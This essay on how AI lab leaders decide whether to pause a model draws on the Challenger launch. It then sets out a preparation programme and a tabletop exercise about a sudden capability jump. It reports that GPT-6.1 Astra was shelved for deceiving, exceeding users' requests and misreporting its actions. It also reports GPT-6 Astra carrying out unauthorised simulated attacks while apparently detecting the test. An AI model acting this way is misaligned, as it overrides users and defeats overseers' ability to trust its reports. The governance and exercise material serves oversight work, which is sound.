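A lab's leaders can be calm, rested and well rehearsed and still release a model they should have held back, because a competitor is about to launch or because they have got used to results that once alarmed them. If leaders usually go wrong this way, most stress training addresses the wrong problem. The best-documented example is NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, after engineers had warned against it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

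### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the launch site might cool to 18°F (−8°C). On the evening of 27 January, they told NASA managers on a conference call that cold would make the rings seal more slowly. The coldest rings so far had flown at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. Bob Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

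NASA's managers objected. When they asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify the danger, he couldn't, and somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled, though he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained at some point that night that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, one that might ground the shuttle until April.

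Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing, with a sketch and photographs of the soot, until they realised they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching.

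Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready, but that night it had tried to prove that the booster wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He noticed the switch only several days later.

The threshold formula for pausing shows how much the switch mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting until April would have cost NASA $300 million and losing a shuttle would have cost $3 billion. Lund thought he had to be certain of disaster to justify waiting, but with these numbers NASA should have waited if the chance of disaster was above about 9%. The threshold would have been lower still if NASA had also counted the crew's lives.

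The launch director and three other senior officials never heard about the objections. Mulloy rang the shuttle programme's manager at about 11.30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought the question had been settled at his own level. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known, although hindsight may have influenced his answer.

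### Misconduct or mistake

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to find misconduct when she began to study the case, but she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) that an archive of more than 122,000 pages changed her mind.

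| | Rogers Commission | Vaughan |
|---|---|---|
| Years of O-ring damage | NASA played down the problem and came to treat it as acceptable | Engineers and managers together judged each new case acceptable |
| Six waivers of a launch restriction | Apparently came at the expense of safety | Followed NASA's rules, which required an extra review and a signed document |
| The engineers' views that night | Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch | Some favoured it, but of 15 working engineers on the call, only the seven opponents testified |
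| Why the launch went ahead | Thiokol gave way to a customer, and senior officials weren't told | People followed the habits that had led them to accept earlier damage |

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage, analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. When the next shuttle came back safely, their decision became a precedent for accepting a little more damage. Boisjoly and others who opposed the launch had helped write the earlier assessments. Tight budgets and a crowded schedule made it seem normal to trade some safety for cost. Doubts also disappeared as reports moved up through NASA, where a day of argument at the lowest level of review was cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

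Unlike a story about reckless managers, her account explains how the same booster engineers had previously obtained a two-month launch delay. But it may understate individual choice. When Boisjoly read her draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Thiokol also had an obvious conflict of interest, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

In 2003, foam from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank damaged its wing, and seven more people died. NASA had got used to foam strikes, as it had to damaged O-rings. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the investigators' report echoed the Challenger findings. The report isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory, because her CV shows that she wrote one of its chapters. But the second accident suggests that recognising the problem once wasn't enough to stop it from happening again.

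### What training could have changed

Stress training would probably have made little difference to the Challenger decision. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final discussion as unemotional and rational. They may have misjudged their own stress, since the managers did limit the decision to fewer people, as groups under threat tend to do. But the main problem was that Lund was calmly answering the wrong question. Boisjoly didn't need practice in speaking up either, since he had done it several times that evening.

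Other preparation might have helped. If the managers had practised asking "do we need proof that it's safe, or proof that it isn't?" before every decision, Lund might have noticed in time that the burden of proof had switched. A rule that the launch director must hear any recommendation against launching directly from the person who made it would have kept Mulloy from treating the matter as closed. NASA could have tested that rule in a drill.

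But no course could have made Thiokol less dependent on NASA or undone years of decisions to accept damaged O-rings. A course also could not have supplied the data on how the rings behaved, which Boisjoly had been trying to get since October.

An AI lab could drift in the same way. Suppose it releases a new model whenever that model goes beyond its instructions at most 10% more often than the previous model. After seven releases, the rate could have almost doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though no single comparison looked alarming. The lab could catch this by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline.

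### The retreat from promises to pause

AI labs have already retreated from commitments to pause unilaterally, a shift the Future of Life Institute criticised. According to its reviewers, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements if rivals have weaker ones, Google DeepMind effectively dropped its earlier commitments, and Meta also backed away from its own.

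The labs' reasons mostly concern competition. In November 2026, OpenAI echoed Anthropic's argument against pausing alone and said its own pause that summer had hurt its competitive position, according to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The argument is plausible, but every lab can make it about the others. If four labs will each pause only after the other three have, none will pause, even if all four would prefer to.

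Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing development in some circumstances. As the Future of Life Institute points out, they would do so only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Their proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

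### GPT-6.1 Astra

Commercial pressure doesn't always decide whether a model is released. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to its authorised task and whether it accurately reported its actions.

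The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson gives OpenAI credit for going ahead despite this. Leaders who cared only about the next launch would probably have chosen differently.

But it was a fairly easy test. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models the week before. OpenAI therefore still had new products to sell. It also kept the underlying model for future versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had some commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to cancel GPT-6.1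 Astra. A model that serves its customers very well and is dangerous mainly to other people would be a much harder case.

Jackson argues that no company should make this decision, because every lab has a financial reason to have the best model on the market, and a rival may be less careful. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The model often showed signs of detecting the simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

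### Can a rehearsal expose a conflict of interest?

One reply to the objection is that exercises can reveal how incentives affect leaders before they face a real decision. For example, organisers could give two groups the same test results, but tell only one that a competitor will launch on Monday. Each person then writes down the probability that the model is dangerous. The competitor's launch may be a good reason to change whether the lab pauses, but it doesn't affect what the model can do. If the group that knows about the launch gives lower probabilities, the news may be affecting how its members read the evidence. With only a handful of leaders, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the lab should use it to start a discussion and not to accuse anyone.

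If the exercise shows that the person who signs off on safety tests has a bonus that depends on the release date, the board can change the bonus the following week.

Rehearsal has limits here because nobody loses money in an exercise. An executive may sincerely choose to delay an imaginary model and then find reasons to release a real one. Exposing a problem doesn't fix it either. Manchester's police, for example, left their duty officer overloaded even after an exercise had revealed the danger. Risks that leaders have come to see as normal are especially hard to find, since the staff who write the scenario have usually got used to them too. A lab could ask a recent recruit or an outsider to write it instead.

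### Putting outsiders in the room

Another reply is that labs can bring into exercises and real decisions board members and independent reviewers, who have less to gain from a launch and haven't spent months getting used to the model's odd behaviour. But they can judge only what the lab shows them. According to Vaughan, NASA's outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

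Labs have begun to let outsiders examine their work more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began working with four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing findings. In April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

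These are improvements on an occasional inspection. However, being able to review a model doesn't mean being able to block it, and a reviewer who needs the lab's money or continued access is in a position rather like Thiokol's. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of their external testing. It also found that outsiders finished some of OpenAI's testing only after many staff had been using the model for a while, which was too late to advise on whether staff should use it.

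OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It made this argument in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The requirement would restore what Lund described as the normal burden of proof, which is to show that it is safe to continue.

Requiring written proof of readiness is not enough. NASA required it, and Thiokol certified Challenger's boosters 19 days before the launch, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of readiness paperwork. Someone who gains nothing from the launch has to be able to reject the documents, and a lab can arrange that itself. For instance, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

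### What needs a law

No lab can solve the competition problem through its own governance, because its board has no power over rivals' models. Only a rule that binds all the major developers, including those in other countries, can assure a careful lab that the others will also have to stop.

In June 2026 the US government overrode a lab's release decision. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Even a year of rehearsing the release decision would not have helped Anthropic's leaders prevent this. The models returned on 1 July.

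That order is a poor template for a general rule. It came after the release and stopped only Anthropic's models, so rivals could benefit while those models were unavailable, though the government later restricted an OpenAI model too. A lab that fears being singled out might also become less willing to tell officials about a capability jump. A law could reduce these problems by applying the same test to every developer before release, and by stating who decides, on what evidence, and what a company must do to resume. Labs would then know the rules and could rehearse the decision. In the meantime, they can at least practise withdrawing a model within hours of an order.

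Governments have incentives of their own. Pressure on NASA for more launches on smaller budgets came partly from the White House and Congress. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Officials responsible for keeping their country ahead should therefore not also decide whether a model is safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate body.

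## A preparation programme for a lab, with one exercise worked through

Training can't remove commercial pressure, but a lab can prepare its on-call staff and senior leaders for a capability jump in about 14 hours each a year, and its board in about six. Nobody has tested this programme as a whole, and the hours are estimates. The evidence for its parts varies a great deal, so each has one of these grades:

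- **Similar tasks:** trials in which professionals handled simulated emergencies much like the job at the lab
- **Distant tasks:** trials in which people did something quite different, such as shooting, flying or fighting fires
- **Reasoning only:** no relevant trial, but an argument or a past failure that supports it

### A year's programme

| Group | Element | Hours a year and frequency | Purpose | Evidence |
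|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call safety and security staff | Try the stop checklist on the real tools | 4 (an hour every three months) | Find broken commands and expired permissions | Similar tasks |
| | Stress training with graded practice | 5 (half a day, then two half-hour refreshers) | Keep working while alarmed | Distant tasks |
| | Short drill in passing on an alert, with a debrief | 2 (half an hour every three months) | Stop skills fading | Similar tasks for the debrief, distant for the drill |
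| | Unannounced test alert | 1 (half an hour twice a year) | Check that someone answers | Reasoning only |
| | Opening of the full exercise | 2 (an hour twice a year) | Hand over to senior leaders | Distant tasks |
| Senior decision group | Agree on triggers, pause thresholds and decision rights | 3 (one session) | Settle arguments before an emergency | Reasoning only |
| | Practise decision controls and listing rival explanations | 1 (one session) | Avoid settling on the first idea | Distant tasks |
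| | Practise difficult conversations and inviting bad news | 2 (an hour twice a year) | Hear doubts early | Distant tasks |
| | Full exercise with debriefs | 8 (four hours twice a year) | Practise the whole response | Distant tasks |
| Board | Set pass marks and check who gains from a launch | 2 (one session) | Reduce conflicts of interest | Reasoning only |
| | Join the end of one full exercise | 2 (once, including reading) | Practise questioning executives | Reasoning only |
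| | Review weaknesses that nobody has repaired | 2 (half an hour every three months) | Make sure repairs happen | Reasoning only |

The frequent short sessions and occasional large ones follow the pattern at American nuclear plants. In 1996, the NRC stopped requiring a full exercise every year. It told operators to maintain their skills with drills between exercises, at least one of which had to combine several main parts of the response.

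All of the board's work has the weakest evidence grade, because researchers can't easily run a trial of a board that changes an executive's bonus. A lab still shouldn't skip this work, because Hurricane Katrina and the Manchester bombing showed what can happen when nobody makes sure that repairs get done.

### If the lab has only one day

The lab should start with whatever would matter in almost any emergency:

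1. In the first 90 minutes, on-call staff try every stop command on a copy of the real system and ring every number on the phone list.
2. Before lunch, the senior group names an incident commander and two deputies, and decides who may stop what. It also writes one trigger for calling an emergency.
3. After lunch, both groups play the first 24 hours of the exercise below, which takes two hours.
4. They spend the last hour on a debrief and an improvement plan.

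Many labs probably lack a clear trigger for an emergency response. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of human control over an AI system should set one off. It recommended that developers agree on how to escalate such incidents and hold regular exercises. Stress training can wait for another day, because even a calm duty officer can't do much if the stop command doesn't work.

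### The Friday score

Some emergency plans begin once people know they have an emergency. For example, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains how to contain an AI system that nobody controls, but not how to detect and verify the loss of control. This exercise covers that earlier stage.

At 6.40 p.m. on a Friday, an automated message reports that a model still in training has solved 78 of 100 hacking tasks. The previous model solved 31, and staff had forecast about 40 for this one. About 200 employees already use the new model as an agent with internet access. The jump might be real, the grader might have a fault, or the answers might have leaked into the training data.

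The organisers decide beforehand what has really happened and don't tell the participants. In this version, a grading fault has added 16 false successes, but the model is still far better than staff expected. Participants play the first 30 minutes in real time, the rest of the first day in 90 minutes and the next two weeks in an hour. Each part ends with a 20-minute debrief. The participants use a harmless test agent on a copy of the lab's systems, and the organisers play everybody outside the lab.

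The exercise has three objectives. A named commander should log a first decision within 30 minutes, the group should write down at least three explanations before choosing a test, and a junior researcher's objection should reach the chief executive in the researcher's own words.

**The first 30 minutes**

| Time and inject | Information withheld | Decision | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
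| 0 minutes: the score arrives | Someone changed the grader on Wednesday | Who is in command? | The on-call safety lead takes command aloud, starts a log and checks what the model can reach | Three people forward the message and wait for each other |
| 8 minutes: an evaluation researcher says the grader "did this in the spring" | The researcher hasn't opened a transcript | Treat the score as a fault? | Ask what the researcher has read, and write down all three explanations | Accept the explanation and go home |
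| 15 minutes: the head of safety, who can pause the training run, is on a flight | The phone list has an old number for the head of security | Who can act instead? | Move to the next name after one missed call, and meanwhile use the on-call lead's own powers | Keep ringing the head of safety |
| 22 minutes: a product manager wants the model online for a demonstration on Monday | No employee's agent has done anything unusual | What to restrict while unsure? | Cut internet access, let offline work continue and set a review for 9 p.m. | Leave everything running until someone finds the cause, or shut down systems without checking what depends on them |

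The on-call lead doesn't have to work out whether the score is real before cutting internet access. Cutting it for an evening does little harm, so under the pause formula even a small chance of a real jump justifies doing so.

The old phone number tests for a problem that nuclear inspectors also look for. Plant operators have 15 minutes to notify outside authorities after declaring an emergency. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) tells inspectors to treat any delay the operator could have prevented, such as one caused by an out-of-date call list, as a failure to comply with the rules.

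**The first 24 hours**

| Time and inject | Information withheld | Decision | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours: a tester has read ten successful transcripts, and two contain no working attack | How many of the 78 successes are false | Which tests to run overnight? | Check every success by hand and give both models fresh problems | Run the same test again |
| 5 hours: a journalist asks whether the lab has "shut down a dangerous model" and wants an answer within an hour | The journalist has one source and doesn't know the score | What to say, and to whom? | One spokesperson confirms only what the log supports, and officials hear from the lab first | Deny that anything has happened, or give the score of 78 as a fact |
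| 14 hours: staff find the grading fault and correct the score to 62 | The results on fresh problems, due that afternoon | Restore internet access? | Compare 62 with the forecast of 40 and keep the restriction | Declare a false alarm because someone found a fault |
| 16 hours: a junior researcher objects that the summary omits three transcripts in which the model went beyond its assigned target | The chief executive won't see the objection unless someone passes it on | Who should hear it? | The chief executive hears it from the researcher and opens a transcript | A manager shortens it to "some minor concerns" |
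| 20 hours: the new model solves 11 of 20 fresh problems and the old one solves 5 | How capable the model is outside tests | What to recommend? | Say the jump is probably real, keep the restriction and order a larger test | Treat 20 problems as proof |

The inject at 14 hours is the hardest because everyone is tired and wants the grading fault to explain the whole result. The model beat the forecast by 38 points, and the fault accounts for only 16 of them. A team that wrote down what each explanation predicted will notice the gap.

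The fresh problems help, but 20 are too few to settle the matter, because two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Participants in the exercise that Ries and colleagues studied valued separating facts, deductions and conclusions, which would help here. The fact is that the model solved 11 problems, the deduction is that it has improved, and the conclusion is that staff should use it offline until Wednesday. People can accept the deduction while rejecting the conclusion.

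**The next two weeks**

| Time and inject | Information withheld | Decision | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3: a rival launches a model and advertises its hacking ability | The rival used different tests, so nobody can compare the scores | Bring the release forward? | Estimate the model's danger and the cost of waiting separately | Become less worried about the model without any new evidence |
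| Day 6: on 200 fresh problems, the new model solves 58% and the old one 27% | Outside testers would find further abilities | Which safeguards to use? | Compare at least three options and invite outside testers | Discuss only release and cancellation |
| Day 10: the project manager asks to restore internet access, but nobody has finished testing the new monitor | The monitor would fail the test | Restore access? | Wait until someone shows that the monitor works | Ask the safety team to prove that restoring access is dangerous |
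| Day 14: the board asks for an account | The board doesn't know that a researcher objected | What should the board see? | Give it the forecast, the objection and the evidence that would reverse the decision | Send a short summary with no doubts in it |

Organisers should not help participants during the exercise. NRC inspectors watch for staff who prompt participants, because a hint can hide a weakness that the exercise was meant to reveal.

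Evaluators should judge each decision by what participants knew when they made it. They should therefore credit a team that cuts internet access over what turns out to be a scoring fault, but not one that carries on and happens to be right.

### Scoring the response

An evaluator can take three measures straight from the log:

- **Time to first decision:** minutes from the first message to a logged decision. A deliberate choice to wait until 9 p.m. counts. Faster isn't always better, so the evaluator should also note whether the lab could reverse the decision.
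- **Rival explanations:** how many different explanations the group wrote down before choosing a test, and how many came with a prediction.
- **Dissent heard:** how long the planted objection took to reach the chief executive, and whether its meaning survived.

These measures miss some things, such as whether a leader listened to the objection or merely sat through it. Other professions assess this with behavioural rating scales, which describe good and poor conduct so that observers can score it. *The Utility of Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS) as an Assessment Tool* (Gittins, 2024) reviews the best-known scale for surgeons. Observers using NOTSS score situation awareness, decision making, communication and teamwork, and leadership from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). In an observational study in Edinburgh, poor scores were associated with far more avoidable incidents during operations.

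British fire services have a similar scale called THINCS (The Incident Command Skills). Butler, Honey and Cohen-Hatton (2020), in *Development of a behavioral marker system for incident command*, built it from interviews with commanders and workshops with experts. The scale covers leadership, decision making and planning, communication, resilience, situational awareness and teamwork.

Cardiff University's *THe INcident Command Skills (THINCS) system* (2020) explains a useful way to score things people fail to do. A commander scores 0 for a skill they should have used if its absence might have endangered people. If the situation didn't call for the skill, the rater leaves it out of the average. Suppose an on-call lead scores 3 for gathering information and 3 for understanding it, but 0 for anticipation because they never consider what the model might do next. The 0 lowers their average for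 situational awareness from 3 to 2. Raters must also write down what they saw, such as "asked for the transcripts at 6.52", and avoid guessing what the person was thinking.

These scales would be more useful if observers agreed more often. In one study, 44 surgeons used NOTSS to score the same six simulated operations. In *The reliability and usability of the Anesthesiologists’ Non-Technical Skills (ANTS) system*, two raters scored 30 anaesthetists in two emergencies each, and in *Translatability and validation of non-technical skills scale for trauma (T-NOTECHS)*, raters scored 61 trauma simulations live. The figures below come from different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable, but in each case 1 means perfect agreement.

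| Scale | What raters scored | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NOTSS | Situation awareness | 0.51 |
| | Decision making | 0.66 |
| | Communication and teamwork | 0.70 |
| | Leadership | 0.72 |
| ANTS | Overall skill | 0.68 |
| | Change between two emergencies | 0.50 |
| T-NOTECHS | Trauma teams | 0.54 (0.44 in an earlier study) |
| THINCS | Fire commanders | No figure in the guide |

Gittins gives 0.7 as the usual minimum and 0.8 as a stricter standard for high-stakes assessments. The Cardiff guide calls THINCS "satisfactorily reliable over time" but gives no number. UKRI's *Improving command skills for fire and rescue service incident response* reports that assessors in seven fire services tried THINCS over seven months and that focus groups then confirmed it was reliable. However, opinions from focus groups are weak evidence of how well raters agree.

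NOTSS raters agreed least about situation awareness and decision making, which matter most after a capability jump. Observers can't see what someone is thinking. A lab can partly solve this by requiring people to state their explanations, expectations and reasons aloud, as they would with decision controls.

No existing scale quite fits a lab. The Ottawa scale for medical crises, described in *Relationship between mindfulness, stress, and performance in medical students*, comes close because it scores whether leaders avoid fixating on one idea, consider alternatives and listen to their team. A lab could add some of the 50 behaviours listed in *Markers of cognitive skills important for team leaders in emergency medical services*, which include some for re-evaluating decisions. For example, raters could score a leader high for asking what would change the decision and low for treating it as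 final.

Even two well-trained raters can't tell much about a person from one exercise. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), 18 anaesthetists each led two simulated crises, and performance in one barely predicted performance in the other (r = 0.21). Sinz and colleagues estimated that each doctor would need more than 20 scenarios, with two raters, to reach a reliability of 0.7. Chief executives won't do that many exercises, so a lab shouldn't use the scores to promote or dismiss anyone. It can use them to guide a debrief, or average them across many people to find a common weakness. *Systematic incident command training* looked for common weaknesses this way, using 1,261 assessments of fire officers.

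Sinz and colleagues gave candidate raters a two-day course and had them practise on videos with agreed scores. Only seven of the nine qualified. Those seven then scored recordings in random order without knowing where each was made. A lab should likewise use raters from outside the project, mix recordings from before and after the training, and remove dates and any mention of the training.

### Learning from four teams

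Most labs have too few teams for an ordinary randomised trial, and comparing scores before and after a course is misleading. If the lab installs a better monitoring tool in the same month, for instance, everyone's scores may improve even if the course had no effect.

A stepped-wedge design avoids this problem by training teams one after another, so the teams still waiting serve as the comparison group. *Process evaluation of the implementation of the ABC method* used it with only four departments for patients with brain injuries. In *Promoting early autism detection and intervention in underserved communities*, a statistician randomly decided when each of four counties would get its training.

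Everyone gets the training eventually, which makes the design easier to accept. The organisers of *THISTLE*, a trial of emergency training in Scottish maternity units, thought it would be unethical to give some units none. A lab with four on-call teams could use its drills every three months as the measurements:

| Team, in random order | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
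| A | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| B | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| C | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| D | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

Suppose every team scores 10 out of 20 in the first round. In the second, team A scores 15 and the others average 12. Team A gained 5 points, but the untrained teams gained 2 without the course, so a better estimate of the course's effect is 3 points. The lab can repeat this calculation when teams B and C get their training, then average the three results. It can't include team D, because by then no untrained team is left for comparison.

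Four teams is about the minimum for this to be convincing. There are 24 orders in which to train them, so if the course did nothing, the true order would fit the scores better than any other about 4% of the time. With three teams there are only six orders, and the chance rises to 17%. Team D has to wait most of a year, so the lab should stagger only the stress training and teach every team at the start how to stop a model.

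Scenarios must be equally hard for all the teams being compared. Eight of the anaesthetists in Sinz's study averaged 3.2 out of 9 in one crisis and 5.9 in another. A lab that used the easier one after its course would wrongly conclude that the training had greatly improved performance. The simplest solution is to give all four teams the same new scenario on the same day. If they can't all meet that day, the organisers can write two matched versions with different details but the same structure: an ambiguous alert, a wrong first explanation, an absent executive and a hidden objection. Half the teams play each version in one round, and they switch in the next.

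*Mono-Professional Simulation-Based Obstetric Training in a Low-Resource Setting* reports a carefully designed study that staggered simulation training for doctors in one of the world's busiest labour wards and found no change in deaths among mothers or babies. A lab should want to know whether its own course also fails to improve outcomes.

The senior decision group is harder to study because there is only one. The lab could instead teach the skills at different times, for example by training leaders to list rival explanations in January and to invite dissent in July. If leaders improve at each skill only after the session that teaches it, the training is a more likely cause than growing familiarity with the exercises.

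The lab can also film the group to see which agreed steps it skips. Wilkinson (2020), in *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, analysed footage of the senior groups that coordinate Britain's response to major emergencies. In simulated exercises, these groups systematically departed from the official method for making joint decisions.

### Risks of the programme

Exercises may make people more confident without making them more capable. Massoth, Röder and colleagues (2019), in *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence*, randomly assigned 135 medical students to practise resuscitation in a realistic or a simpler simulation. Those in the realistic one learned no more but became overconfident. This may not be a general problem, since *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* pooled five studies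 and found almost no difference in confidence (0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.28). A lab can check for overconfidence by asking participants to predict their scores before the debrief. One good performance also doesn't prove that a lab has fixed a problem. The NRC warns its inspectors that the operator may simply have fielded a well-drilled team.

Staff can also become too used to one kind of crisis. After three exercises in which the Friday score turns out to be real, they will stop looking for scoring faults. To prevent a similar habit, the NRC (2012) advised that consecutive exercises about an attack on a plant should not both involve little or no release of radiation. A lab could pick the hidden truth at random before each exercise, and at least once a year use a different sort of problem, such as an ability that grows slowly over months without setting off an alert.

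If participants find out the scenario beforehand, the exercise mostly tests their memory. The NRC may require a nuclear plant to repeat an exercise if staff have recently practised much of the same scenario. A lab should show the script to only two or three people and have a spare script ready. It should also mark every page as an exercise, because a journalist who gets hold of a fictional memo about a dangerous model could easily believe it.

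The last risk is wasting people's time. For a lab with 30 on-call staff, eight senior leaders and seven board members, the programme takes 574 hours a year, about a third of one full-time job. Designing and rating the exercises takes additional time, and the NRC budgets 80 to 85 hours just to inspect one. A lab that can't spare the time for all of it should drop the second full exercise first and keep the checks on its stop commands. The lab should also drop any course that shows no benefit after two years of staggered training.
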